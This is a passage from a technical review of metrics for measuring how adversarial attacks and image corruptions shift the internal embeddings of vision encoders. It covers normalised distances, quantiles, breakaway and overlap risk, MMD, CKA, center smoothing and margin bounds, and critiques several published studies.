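To measure the worst case for each picture, Liu and colleagues apply each kind of edit at five strengths and find the radius of the smallest ball that contains the resulting embeddings. They then average this radius over all pictures. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for a large DINOv2 encoder and 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. A single average over all the edits would have hidden this reversal, and averaging over different attacks could hide a similar one.

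### Following the shift through a network

Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, applied most of this procedure to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.67% of the test images correctly, and they attacked those 9,267 images. They recorded activations at ten checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | What it records | Entries |
|---|---|---|
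| 1 | The image itself | 3,072 |
| 2 and 3 | Convolutional layers | 65,536 each |
| 4 | Convolutional layers | 32,768 |
| 5 | Convolutional layers | 16,384 |
| 6 | Convolutional layers | 8,192 |
| 7 | The pooled embedding | 512 |
| 8 to 10 | The head's output, from raw class scores to the predicted label | 10 each |

Steinberg and Munro used three untargeted attacks: FGSM, with one step of 3/255; the basic iterative method, with ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 3/255; and the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They rounded the images from the first two attacks to whole grey levels, but not those from the third, because rounding would essentially have undone that attack.

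For each image and checkpoint, they computed the Euclidean and cosine distances between the clean and attacked activations. They divided each distance by the average of the same measure over all 42,934,011 pairs of clean images at that checkpoint, then plotted the full distribution of normalised shifts and marked the mean.

| Attack | Success rate | Images in the results |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.20% | 7,710 |
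| Basic iterative method | 99.71% | 9,240 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 9,267 |

The average normalised shift mostly grew with depth under all three attacks, but it was smaller at checkpoint 8, just after the head's linear layer, than in the embedding at checkpoint 7. This is probably because the linear layer reduces 512 activations to ten scores and so discards movement in most directions. The basic iterative method produced the smoothest growth, while FGSM produced a jump between checkpoints 8 and 9.

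Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the network every time but caused the smallest changes to the internal activations. This fits its design, since it minimizes the change to the image needed to fool the network, while the other two work within a fixed limit and do not try to stay below it. The attacks therefore rank differently by success rate than by embedding shift. However, the perturbations also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

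Steinberg and Munro counted only successful attacks, which excluded 1,557 images under FGSM. Their results therefore show how far the activations moved when the label changed, not how far each attack moves a typical image. This difference matters most when comparing networks. If an attack fools a robust network on only 10% of images, an average over successful attacks covers only the 10% that were easiest to fool. An average over all attacked images avoids this selection.

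Counting only successful attacks also fixes the result at checkpoint 10. The activations there are 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class, so every successful attack moves them by the same distance. If the ten classes are equally common, two random images have different labels about 90% of the time, so the normalised shift is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

Normalised shifts were larger with Euclidean distance than with cosine distance at every other checkpoint. Steinberg and Munro suggest this may be because cosine distance ignores changes in length. Part of the gap may also come from how the two distances are related. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so a normalised Euclidean shift of 0.5 becomes a normalised cosine shift of at most 0.25. Two papers reporting a "normalised shift" can therefore differ by a factor of two or more on the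 same images.

The shift also grows with depth in larger networks. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks on five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They attacked 50 photographs from each of eight classes, targeting each of the other seven classes in turn, and measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations at four layers in each network. The similarity fell with depth in every network. Under the basic iterative method and PGD, it dropped to nearly 0.2 in the last measured layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack again typically caused smaller shifts.

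Mikriukov and colleagues call this decline a "snowball effect" and describe it as exponential, but four layers per network are too few to establish the shape of the curve. They did not divide by the typical distance between clean images. Different photographs may have more similar activations in early layers than in late ones, which would make a shift of the same normalised size look larger in the late layers. The normalised results of Steinberg and Munro are stronger evidence that shifts grow with depth, but they come from one small network. Neither study included a noise baseline, so the growth may not be specific to attacks.

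An experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests that the kind of change matters as well as its size. They trained two denoisers, networks that try to remove an adversarial perturbation before classification, and tested them on images attacked with a budget of 4 grey levels. The first denoiser's output differed from the clean image by an average of 0.014 per pixel value, and the second's by 0.036. Yet the classifier was right on 20.0% of the first denoiser's images, compared with 51.4% of the second's. They attribute the first denoiser's failure to the classifier's later layers amplifying the small part of the perturbation that remained.

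## Comparing the shift with distances between other images

Researchers can interpret the distance between two embeddings only by comparing it with the distances between different images. Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked the same 1,000 photographs on several encoders, using five steps of untargeted PGD with ε = 0.05. The median cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings was 0.97 on a variant of MoCo v2 and 0.88 on PixPro, another encoder trained without labels, so the shift was larger on PixPro by this measure. Relative to the distances between different photographs, the shift was larger on the MoCo variant, probably because the cone effect described earlier is stronger there. The median Euclidean shift was greater than the distance between 47% of pairs of different photographs on the MoCo variant, compared with 14% on PixPro.

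### Where one scale fails

The normalised shift corrects for this, but it uses the same typical distance for every image, even though some regions of an embedding space are much more crowded than others. Suppose five images have two-dimensional embeddings, three close together and two far away. An untargeted attack moves each embedding by 2.

| Image | Clean embedding | Attacked embedding | Clean embeddings closer than its own |
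|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | B |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | C |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | A and B |
| D | (8, 6) | (8, 4) | none |
| E | (8, −6) | (8, −4) | none |

The ten distances between clean embeddings are 1, 1, 1.41, 9.22, 9.22, 9.43, 10, 10, 10.63 and 12, with a mean of 7.39. Every image therefore has a normalised shift of 2/7.39 = 0.27. A shift of 2 is small compared with the distances from D and E to other images, but it is enough to leave the attacked version of A, B or C closer to another image than to its own original.

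If the images have labels, one remedy is to use a separate scale for each class. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, attacked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, aiming each at ten unlikely classes. They divided each attacked embedding's average distance from its original class by the average distance within that class, and its average distance from the target class by the average distance between the two classes. An ordinary image would score about 1 on both ratios. Across AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the attacked images averaged 1.07 to 1.34 on the first ratio and 0.73 to 0.80 on the second, so they had moved away from their own class and towards the target. After adversarial training with an added penalty on the embedding shift, the averages were 0.98 to 0.99 and 0.87 to 0.92, so the attacked images still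 moved somewhat towards the target.

### Quantiles

Petrov and Kwiatkowska proposed a set of measures that require no labels. The universal quantile of an attacked image is the share of clean pairs that are no farther apart than the attack moved it:

q = P[ ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ]

where a and b are random clean images. In the toy set, three of the ten clean distances are at most 2, so q is 30% for every image. Doubling all the activations would leave it unchanged. To estimate the distribution of clean distances, Petrov and Kwiatkowska used 10,000 images, which provide about 50 million pairs.

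A quantile is easier to interpret than a ratio, but shifts of very different sizes can get the same score. No clean distance in the toy set lies between 1.41 and 9.22, so shifts of 2 and 9 both score 30%. Any shift of 12 or more scores 100%. The universal quantile also uses one scale for the whole space, so a shift of a given size gets the same score for A and D.

For a targeted attack on image x with target t, the relative quantile is the fraction of the original distance that remains:

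‖h(x + δ) − h(t)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(t)‖

Despite its name, the relative quantile is a ratio, and a lower value means a better imitation. If an attack moves A by 2 straight towards D, the distance falls from 10 to 8 and the relative quantile is 0.8. If the target is B, the attack can reach it exactly, so the relative quantile is 0.

### Nearest neighbours

The breakaway risk accounts for crowding by comparing each attacked image with every other clean image. Petrov and Kwiatkowska define it as the probability that the worst perturbation of x lands closer to another image a than to x itself:

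P[ ‖h(x + δ) − h(a)‖ < ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ]

where δ is the perturbation that moves the embedding farthest. Each of the five toy images has four others to compare with, or 20 comparisons in all. The last column of the table lists four cases in which another image is closer, so the breakaway risk is 4/20, or 20%.

Since a real dataset contains many distant images, a very low breakaway risk can still be serious. At a risk of 0.25%, about 25 of every 10,000 other images are closer to the attacked image than its original is. Nearest-neighbour accuracy, the share of attacked images whose nearest clean embedding is their own, is a stricter test. In the toy set, it is 2/5, or 40%.

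The k-neighbour recovery relaxes this test by requiring only that the original be among the k nearest clean embeddings. With k = 2, A, B, D and E pass, so recovery is 80%. With k = 3, it is 100%. The result depends on how many images the researcher includes, since the original is more likely to be among the ten nearest of 1,000 images than among the ten nearest of a million.

These measures also depend on the direction of the attack. If the attack had moved A to (−2, 0) instead of (2, 0), the shift would still have been 2, but the nearest clean embedding would still have been A's own. An untargeted attack maximises distance from the clean embedding regardless of where other images lie, so a breakaway risk computed this way can miss smaller shifts directly towards another image.

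Confusing two photographs may not be a serious failure if they are nearly identical. Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that such pairs are rare in a varied dataset, and that an image should in any case be closest to a copy of itself that looks the same. The second argument fails if the perturbation budget is large enough to turn one photograph into the other.

### Overlap between two images

The overlap risk tests whether an attacker can make two images trade places. For a pair x and t, the researcher attacks each image to imitate the other. Overlap occurs when the attacked t is closer to the clean x than the attacked x is:

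‖h(t + δₜ) − h(x)‖ < ‖h(x + δₓ) − h(x)‖

The adversarial margin is the left side minus the right side, divided by the clean distance ‖h(x) − h(t)‖. When the pair overlaps, the margin is negative and its size measures the overlap.

Suppose an attacker can move any toy embedding by up to 2 towards its target. A and D are 10 apart, so the attacked D is 8 from the clean A, and the attacked A is 2 from the clean A. The margin is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A and B are only 1 apart, so the attacker can move either one exactly onto the other, and the margin is (0 − 1)/1 = −1. Three of the ten pairs (AB, AC and BC) overlap, so the overlap risk is 30%. The median margin is 0.57, which alone would not show these overlaps.

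### Comparing whole sets of embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the clean embeddings as a group with the attacked ones as a group. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/m²), where m is the median distance between all the embeddings, clean and attacked. Then

MMD² = mean k(clean, clean) + mean k(attacked, attacked) − 2 × mean k(clean, attacked)

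If the two groups occupy the same positions, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. For the toy attack, m² is 65 and MMD² is about 0.024.

Researchers use a permutation test to judge whether an MMD² value is large. They pool the clean and attacked embeddings, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute MMD². They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD² at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value indicates that the attack changed the overall distribution.

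A large p-value is weak evidence that the embeddings did not move. Each attacked embedding usually lies near its original, so the clean and attacked groups resemble each other more closely than two groups from a random split do. In the MNIST study by Ismalej and colleagues, one attack moved embeddings by 7% of the typical distance, yet the p-value was 0.918. A test that shuffles only within pairs, either swapping each clean embedding with its attacked version or leaving both in place, would suit such data better.

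Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among the images before and after the attack. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used it to compare layers and networks. Let X and Y be tables of clean and attacked embeddings, with one row per image, after subtracting each column's average. As *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives it, the linear version is

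CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating all the attacked embeddings together or multiplying them by a constant does not change it. Because of the centring, neither does moving them all by the same vector.

The next table shows these measures for three changes in the toy set. The first is the attack above. In the second, only D and E move, swapping places. In the third, every embedding moves 12 to the right.

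| Measure | Each moves by 2 | D and E swap | All move right by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised shift | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1.62 |
| Mean universal quantile | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Breakaway risk | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Recovery, k = 2 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| MMD² | 0.024 | 0 | 0.77 |
| CKA | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |

MMD² is zero for the swap because the five positions are the same as before, although any head that distinguishes D from E would now get both wrong. The swap also has little effect on CKA, less than the small attack has, because exchanging D and E is almost the same as reflecting the whole set. Moving all the embeddings right has no effect on CKA, even though a head that separated A, B and C from D and E by their first entry would now put all five on the same side.

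The measures that match each image with its own original detect all three changes, but they cannot show whether the images moved independently or together. A CKA of 1 with a large normalised shift indicates that the attack preserved the arrangement of the images, so a head adjusted for the common movement might still work. MMD is useful when the attacked embeddings leave the region that clean images occupy and a detector might therefore notice them.

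### Problems with CKA

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that a high CKA shows that two layers preserve similar geometry, not that one copies the other. *The Confidence Score* (2026) notes that CKA can also neglect local structure, which is what small attacks disrupt.

The standard estimate of linear CKA is also too high when embeddings have many entries and there are few images. For two unrelated sets of random Gaussian embeddings with p entries and n images, it is about p/(p + n). With AlexNet's 4,096 entries, that is 0.98 for 100 images and 0.29 for 10,000, although the true alignment is zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to representations or shuffling their pairing raised the standard score, but not a debiased version. In an attack experiment, the same bias would make the damage look smaller than it is.

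In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard estimate is biased because it includes each image's similarity to itself, which is always high. If the researcher records only a sample of the neurons, comparing each neuron with itself adds a second bias. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no estimator of CKA can be free of bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular estimator that corrects only for the sampling of images can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when the neurons are also a sample. Neuron sampling is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since anyone with white-box access to a classifier can read the whole embedding.

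Xiong and colleagues instead study the centred kernel distance, which subtracts one set's table of centred similarities from the other's rather than dividing. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator whose error shrinks as the numbers of images and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the images. They do not recommend the distance over every other measure. Like CKA, it ignores rotations and movements common to all the embeddings, but unlike CKA, it responds to a change in scale.

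Using a large sample is still the simplest precaution. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA gave stable values with 10,000 ImageNet images, but a version with a narrow kernel, which emphasises close neighbours, needed 30,000.

### A certified alternative: center smoothing

Every measure above that relies on an attack can make an encoder look too stable if the attack is weak. Center smoothing instead replaces the encoder with a smoothed version and gives an upper limit on the shift that holds for any attack, except with a small, known probability. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) embeds many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the embeddings. The centre of that ball is the smoothed embedding.

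The guarantee holds because two balls must overlap. Suppose a ball of radius R around the smoothed embedding of x contains more than half of the noisy embeddings of every image within an L2 distance ε of x. For any such image, the smallest ball that contains at least half of its noisy embeddings is centred on its smoothed embedding and has a radius of at most R. The two balls' shares of that image's noisy embeddings add up to more than 100%, so the balls must share a point. Both smoothed embeddings are within R of that point, so they are at most 2R apart.

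Finding R requires only noisy copies of x. A known property of Gaussian noise limits how much the share of embeddings inside a ball can fall when the image moves by ε. If ε equals the noise's standard deviation σ, a ball that contains about 87% of the noisy embeddings of x is large enough under Kumar and Goldstein's usual settings. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so they use the sampled embedding with the lowest median distance to the others as the centre. This raises the bound from 2R to 3R. For cosine distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality only approximately, their method gives 10R. For embeddings of length 1, it is better to certify the Euclidean distance and convert the result.

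The certificate for each image holds with 99% probability over the random samples, though the procedure may return no result. The certificate applies only to the smoothed encoder, so an application that runs the original encoder on a single image gets no guarantee. Kumar and Goldstein used 10,000 noisy copies to compute each smoothed output and up to a million to certify it, which took one to three minutes per example.

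The certified perturbations are also small. With a million samples and the usual settings, the method cannot certify an L2 perturbation larger than about 2.8σ. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels of noise, which limits the certified perturbation to at most 0.7. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows L2 changes more than eight times as large, so these certificates do not cover it. They are more useful for comparing encoders, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska converted the certified radii to universal quantiles to do this.

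### The benchmark

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested seven encoders based on ResNet-50. One was trained with ImageNet labels and the other six without labels. The attacks used 1,000 photographs from PASS, a dataset that contains no people or identifiable information, with L∞ budgets of 0.05 and 0.10, or about 13 and 26 grey levels. The first two columns below are medians at ε = 0.05. A high universal quantile means a large shift, and a high relative quantile means a poor imitation.

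| Encoder | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with labels | 98.7% | 27.4% | 0.120% | 92.5% | −18.6% |
| PixPro | 14.4% | 37.6% | 0.190% | 39.7% | 4.1% |
| AMDIM | 81.3% | 44.3% | 0.414% | 34.3% | 2.7% |
| SimCLR | 43.7% | 36.4% | 0.039% | 45.6% | 1.2% |
| SimSiam | 72.6% | 28.1% | 0.146% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
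| MoCo, non-semantic negatives | 46.8% | 22.2% | 0.211% | 93.5% | −27.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 65.1% | 20.5% | 0.254% | 91.8% | −16.5% |

No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM was the hardest to push towards a chosen target and had the lowest overlap risk, 2.7 times lower than MoCo v2's. It also had the highest breakaway risk, 10.5 times that of SimCLR. An attacker could move its embeddings far enough to pass many other images, but had trouble steering them to a particular one. AMDIM could therefore rank as the most or the least robust encoder, depending on the measure.

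Some measures did not distinguish between the encoders. After 50 untargeted steps, the median universal quantile was 99.9% for all seven, and nearest-neighbour accuracy was at most 0.1%.

The attacks were also weaker than their budgets allowed. Each step changed a pixel value by 0.001, so 50 steps could move it at most 0.05 from its random start, which is half the width of the permitted range at ε = 0.05 and a quarter at ε = 0.10. Doubling the budget should never make the best possible imitation worse, but the median relative quantile was higher at 0.10 than at 0.05 for all seven encoders. The five-step results partly reflect how each encoder responds to random noise, and the overlap risks come from only ten steps. The rankings may therefore change under stronger attacks, although the finding that the measures disagree is less likely to change.

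The overlap risk also differed widely between two transformers. It was 19.8% for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and 62.8% for MoCo v3. Petrov and Kwiatkowska take this as evidence that the training objective matters more than the architecture. However, the MAE encoder was a large transformer and the MoCo v3 encoder was a small one, so size may explain part of the gap.

### Adversarial training without labels

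Petrov and Kwiatkowska then fine-tuned MoCo v2 for ten more passes through ImageNet on a mixture of clean and attacked images, without labels. They made three versions, each with a different attack: a targeted embedding attack, an untargeted one, and one that maximised MoCo's training loss. The first row shows the accuracy of a linear head on ImageNet.

| Measure | Original | Targeted | Untargeted | Training loss |
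|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps, ε = 0.05 | 99.9% | 75.4% | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps, ε = 0.10 | 99.9% | 91.7% | 65.3% | 18.4% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median margin | −16.5% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |

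All three versions improved on every measure but lost 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. The version trained against MoCo's own loss was the most stable and the least accurate. The embedding attacks used Euclidean distance, but cosine similarity improved too. After 50 untargeted steps at ε = 0.05, the median cosine similarity to the clean embedding rose from 0.15 in the original to between 0.52 and 0.72 in the fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned versions also had smaller certified radii under center smoothing, a result that does not depend on the strength of an attack.

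Petrov and Kwiatkowska's figures show one exception to their claim that even the worst fine-tuned version beat the best standard encoder on every measure. The version trained on targeted attacks had a breakaway risk of 0.049%, against 0.039% for SimCLR. The overlap risk of zero should also be read with caution, because it was measured using attacks of only ten very short steps. In the cat and dog test described earlier, 50-step attacks fooled a private head almost as often on the fine-tuned versions as on the original.

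Fine-tuning MoCo v3 in the same way had mixed results. It lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.3 points and reduced the overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%. But the breakaway risk rose from 0.230% to between 0.285% and 0.406%, and nearest-neighbour accuracy stayed at zero. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low for the training to take full effect.

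## What a single embedding distance leaves out

An embedding shift measures how far an image's embedding moved, but the user of a classifier usually wants to know whether the predicted label is still correct. For a linear head, a short derivation shows that a small enough shift guarantees the label stays the same, while a large shift may or may not change it.

### The margin bound

Let a be the class that the head assigns to the clean image and j any other class, with weights wₐ and wⱼ. The gap between their scores is

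mⱼ = zₐ − zⱼ = (wₐ − wⱼ)·h(x) + bₐ − bⱼ

When a perturbation moves the embedding by Δh, the gap becomes

mⱼ + (wₐ − wⱼ)·Δh

The label can change only if this falls to zero or below for some class j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the gap shrinks by at most ‖wₐ − wⱼ‖ ‖Δh‖. The label is therefore safe if

‖Δh‖ < the smallest value of mⱼ / ‖wₐ − wⱼ‖ over all other classes j

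The right-hand side, called the safe radius, is the distance from the clean embedding to the nearest decision boundary. A shift of exactly that length reaches the boundary if it points straight at it.

In the first example of an embedding shift, the clean embedding was (1.00, 0.90), with the scores for classes A and B as its two entries. The gap between the scores is 0.10, and the difference between the two classes' weights is (1, −1), which has length 1.41. Dividing the gap by this length gives a safe radius of 0.071. The perturbation that changed the label moved the embedding by 0.085, just beyond this radius, while the other perturbation moved it by 2 and did not change the label.

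With more than two classes, the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest. Suppose class B trails by 1 and its weight difference has length 1, while class C trails by 2 and its weight difference has length 4. B's boundary is then at distance 1 and C's is at distance 0.5, so the margin alone (the gap to the highest other score) is not enough to compute the safe radius.

A second example shows how badly distance alone can mislead. An image has the embedding (10, 1), and the head assigns class A if the second coordinate exceeds 0.9. The safe radius is therefore 0.1, meaning that no shift shorter than this can change the class.

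| Shift | New embedding | Euclidean shift | Cosine distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.2) | (10, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.0002 | not A |
| (0, 5) | (10, 6) | 5 | 0.096 | A |

The harmless shift is 25 times larger than the harmful one in Euclidean distance and nearly 500 times larger in cosine distance. Both shifts exceed the safe radius, so the bound guarantees nothing about either.

Larger embeddings can typically shift even farther in a random direction without changing the predicted class. In an embedding with p entries, a random shift typically has only 1/√p of its length along any particular line. For AlexNet's 4,096 entries that is 1/64, so a random shift would typically have to be about 64 times the safe radius to reach the nearest boundary. An attacker can choose a direction that reaches the boundary with a much smaller shift, which helps explain how Carlini and Wagner's attack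 could fool a network every time while moving its activations the least.

The bound also applies only to the perturbation that produced the shift. A guarantee for every perturbation within the budget requires an upper limit on the largest possible shift, and an attack gives only a lower limit.

### How much of the shift reaches the scores

The term (wₐ − wⱼ)·Δh depends on the head as well as the encoder. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, measured both parts under FGSM. They used eight ResNet-50 encoders, one trained with labels and seven without, and computed two ratios:

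D = average cosine distance between clean and attacked scores / average cosine distance between clean and attacked embeddings

M = the same ratio with Euclidean distances

A high D means the scores turned more than the embedding did. With linear heads on CIFAR-10, the SwAV encoder had a D of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a D of 1.5 and lost 58%. The encoder trained with labels fits this pattern less well, since its D of 1.8 was higher than SimCLR's but it lost only 53%.

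In their *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan and colleagues used the two ratios together to predict the loss of accuracy. The ratios accounted for 71% of the variation in this loss between encoders on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 56% on ImageNet. With only eight encoders, two random predictors would account for about 29% on average, so the evidence is suggestive at best. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the ratios accounted for 52% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

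Unlike D, M depends on the arbitrary scale of the embeddings. SwAV's M of 17.4 on ImageNet, compared with 3.0 for the encoder trained with labels, may therefore partly reflect that scale. Çağatan and colleagues also tried to explain robustness using the distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10, but found no meaningful correlation.

### The constant encoder

The margin bound guarantees that a label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Suppose an encoder returns the same vector for every image. No attack can move its embeddings, so the shift is zero at every budget. Any head built on it gives every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time, with or without an attack. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is therefore also zero.

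Comparing the shift with distances between other images only partly solves the problem. If an encoder gives every image the same embedding, the normalised shift is zero divided by zero. The universal quantile is 100%, the worst possible score, because every distance between clean embeddings is zero and so no greater than the shift. The breakaway risk is 0%, the best possible score, because no other image is strictly closer to the attacked image than the original is.

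A slightly less extreme encoder, which outputs only a picture's average brightness on a 0-to-1 scale, would pass all of these tests. An attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255 can change this average by at most 0.016. If two photographs typically differ by 0.2, the normalised shift is at most 0.08, even though the encoder's output is not enough to distinguish a cat from a dog.

The most stable of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's three fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 was also the least accurate. A small embedding shift is therefore a good sign only alongside evidence that the embedding is still useful, such as the clean accuracy of a head trained on it.

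### Do accuracy and geometry rank defences oppositely?

In a study of 48 small MNIST networks, Ismalej and colleagues report that the defence with the best robust accuracy had the least stable embeddings. They trained three networks normally and 45 adversarially, using three attacks, five perturbation budgets and three random seeds. Each network was trained on only 1,000 digits.

FGSM, the L2 attack and the scaled-gradient attack each take one step from the clean image. Unlike FGSM, the other two keep the gradient's proportions. The L2 attack scales the gradient to length ε, and the scaled-gradient attack scales it so that its largest entry has magnitude ε. FGSM and the scaled-gradient attack used the same L∞ budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255, while the L2 attack used L2 budgets from 0.125 to 2.

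Ismalej and colleagues first scored each defended network on the attack used to train it. At the middle budget, which was 8/255 for the two L∞ attacks, the network trained on the scaled-gradient attack lost 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the networks trained on FGSM and on the L2 attack lost 10.5 and 11.2. But averaged over all three attacks, the normalised shift was largest for the network trained on the scaled-gradient attack, at 0.095. That network also had the lowest neighbour recovery, with the original among the ten nearest clean embeddings for 77% of attacked images. The network trained on FGSM had the smallest shift and the highest neighbour recovery.

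The accuracy scores are not directly comparable because the scaled-gradient attack is much weaker than FGSM. Under the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i. The scaled-gradient attack raises it by ε times the sum of gᵢ²/max|g|, which is never larger. At ε = 8/255, its perturbations had a quarter of the L2 norm of FGSM's. The undefended network lost 5.5 points of accuracy under the scaled-gradient attack and 23.2 under FGSM. Training on the scaled-gradient attack therefore recovered 1.1 points against that attack, while training on FGSM recovered 12.7 against FGSM.

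The conflict disappears when all the networks face the same FGSM attack. These are the results at the largest budget, 32/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy lost (fraction) | Normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 53.3% | 0.326 | 0.206 |
| Scaled-gradient attack | 91.4% | 19.2% | 0.721 | 0.300 |
| None | 89.3% | 3.8% | 0.856 | 0.414 |

The three networks rank in the same order by accuracy loss and by embedding shift. The network trained on the L2 attack falls between the other two on both measures, with an accuracy loss of 0.412 and a shift of about a quarter of the typical distance.

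Accuracy loss and embedding shift also rank the networks in the same order when each is tested only on the attack used to train it. At 16/255, the network trained on the scaled-gradient attack lost 8.9 points of accuracy and had a normalised shift of 0.072 in its original 64-entry embeddings. The network trained on FGSM lost 18.6 points and had a shift of 0.145. The reported reversal therefore came mainly from comparing accuracy under one attack with embedding shift averaged over three.

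Under the L2 attack at the largest budget, the network trained on the scaled-gradient attack lost 66.6 points of accuracy, against 47.0 for the one trained on FGSM. Yet its MMD² in the original embeddings, which compares the clean and attacked images as groups, was lower, at 0.0065 against 0.0089. In this case the network whose embeddings shifted less by this measure lost more accuracy, which reverses the main claim.

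Even where embedding shift and accuracy give the same ranking, the sizes of the improvements differ. Under FGSM at 32/255, training on the scaled-gradient attack reduced the shift 55% as much as training on FGSM did, but prevented only 25% as much loss of accuracy. The margin bound offers a plausible explanation. Reducing a shift from five times the safe radius to three times is a large improvement in stability, but the image may still be misclassified.

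### Sixty-four dimensions or three

Ismalej and colleagues calculated their main shifts and recovery rates from embeddings they had reduced to three dimensions with M-PHATE. This reduction makes the networks look much less stable than they do in the original embeddings.

| Network and attack | Neighbour recovery, 64 dimensions | Neighbour recovery, 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, FGSM at 4/255 | 100% | 78% |
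| Undefended, FGSM at 16/255 | 87% | 25% |
| Trained on the scaled-gradient attack, same attack at 16/255 | 100% | 84% |

At 4/255, the attack moved the undefended network's embeddings by 0.073 of the typical distance in 64 dimensions and by 0.097 in three. The shift in three dimensions was only a third larger, but it was enough to separate 22% of the images from their originals. Three dimensions probably cannot preserve most of the small distances between neighbouring images, so the reduction itself separates some attacked images from their originals. A classification head uses the original 64 activations, so they are a better basis for claims about the classifier.

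Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that equal values of ε produced unequal tests, and propose matching attacks by the size of the perturbation they actually apply. They also note that their results come from small networks and one-step attacks. None of the networks was tested against PGD. This omission matters most for the networks trained on FGSM, because that training risks catastrophic overfitting.

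### Cosine similarity and diagnosis

*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, gives a clearer example of a mismatch between embedding distance and performance, though it tested black-box attacks and image corruptions rather than FGSM or PGD. It used four encoders trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. Three were trained on medical images and the fourth, I-JEPA, on ordinary photographs. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a small network and a linear classifier on top of it to detect 14 diseases.

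AUROC measures diagnostic performance as the probability that the classifier gives a random image with a disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Strong Gaussian noise lowered both AUROC and embedding similarity for I-JEPA. Cosine similarity to the clean embeddings dropped to 0.33, and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.54.

Changes in brightness and contrast, however, lowered cosine similarity to 0.39 for CheXWorld and 0.41 for X-WIN, two of the medical encoders, at the first of four levels. AUROC kept falling through the fourth level, so the largest change in the embedding's direction did not coincide with the worst diagnostic performance.

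The first level, which Mansur and colleagues describe as the mildest, is a drastic change. For brightness, it multiplies every pixel value by 0.3. For contrast, it shrinks differences from the average to a fifth of their original size. The four brightness factors are 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.2, so the first darkens the picture more than threefold, while the last brightens it about twofold. The results therefore show that darkening can move an embedding a long way while harming diagnosis less than brightening does, not that a mild edit moves embeddings farther than a severe one.

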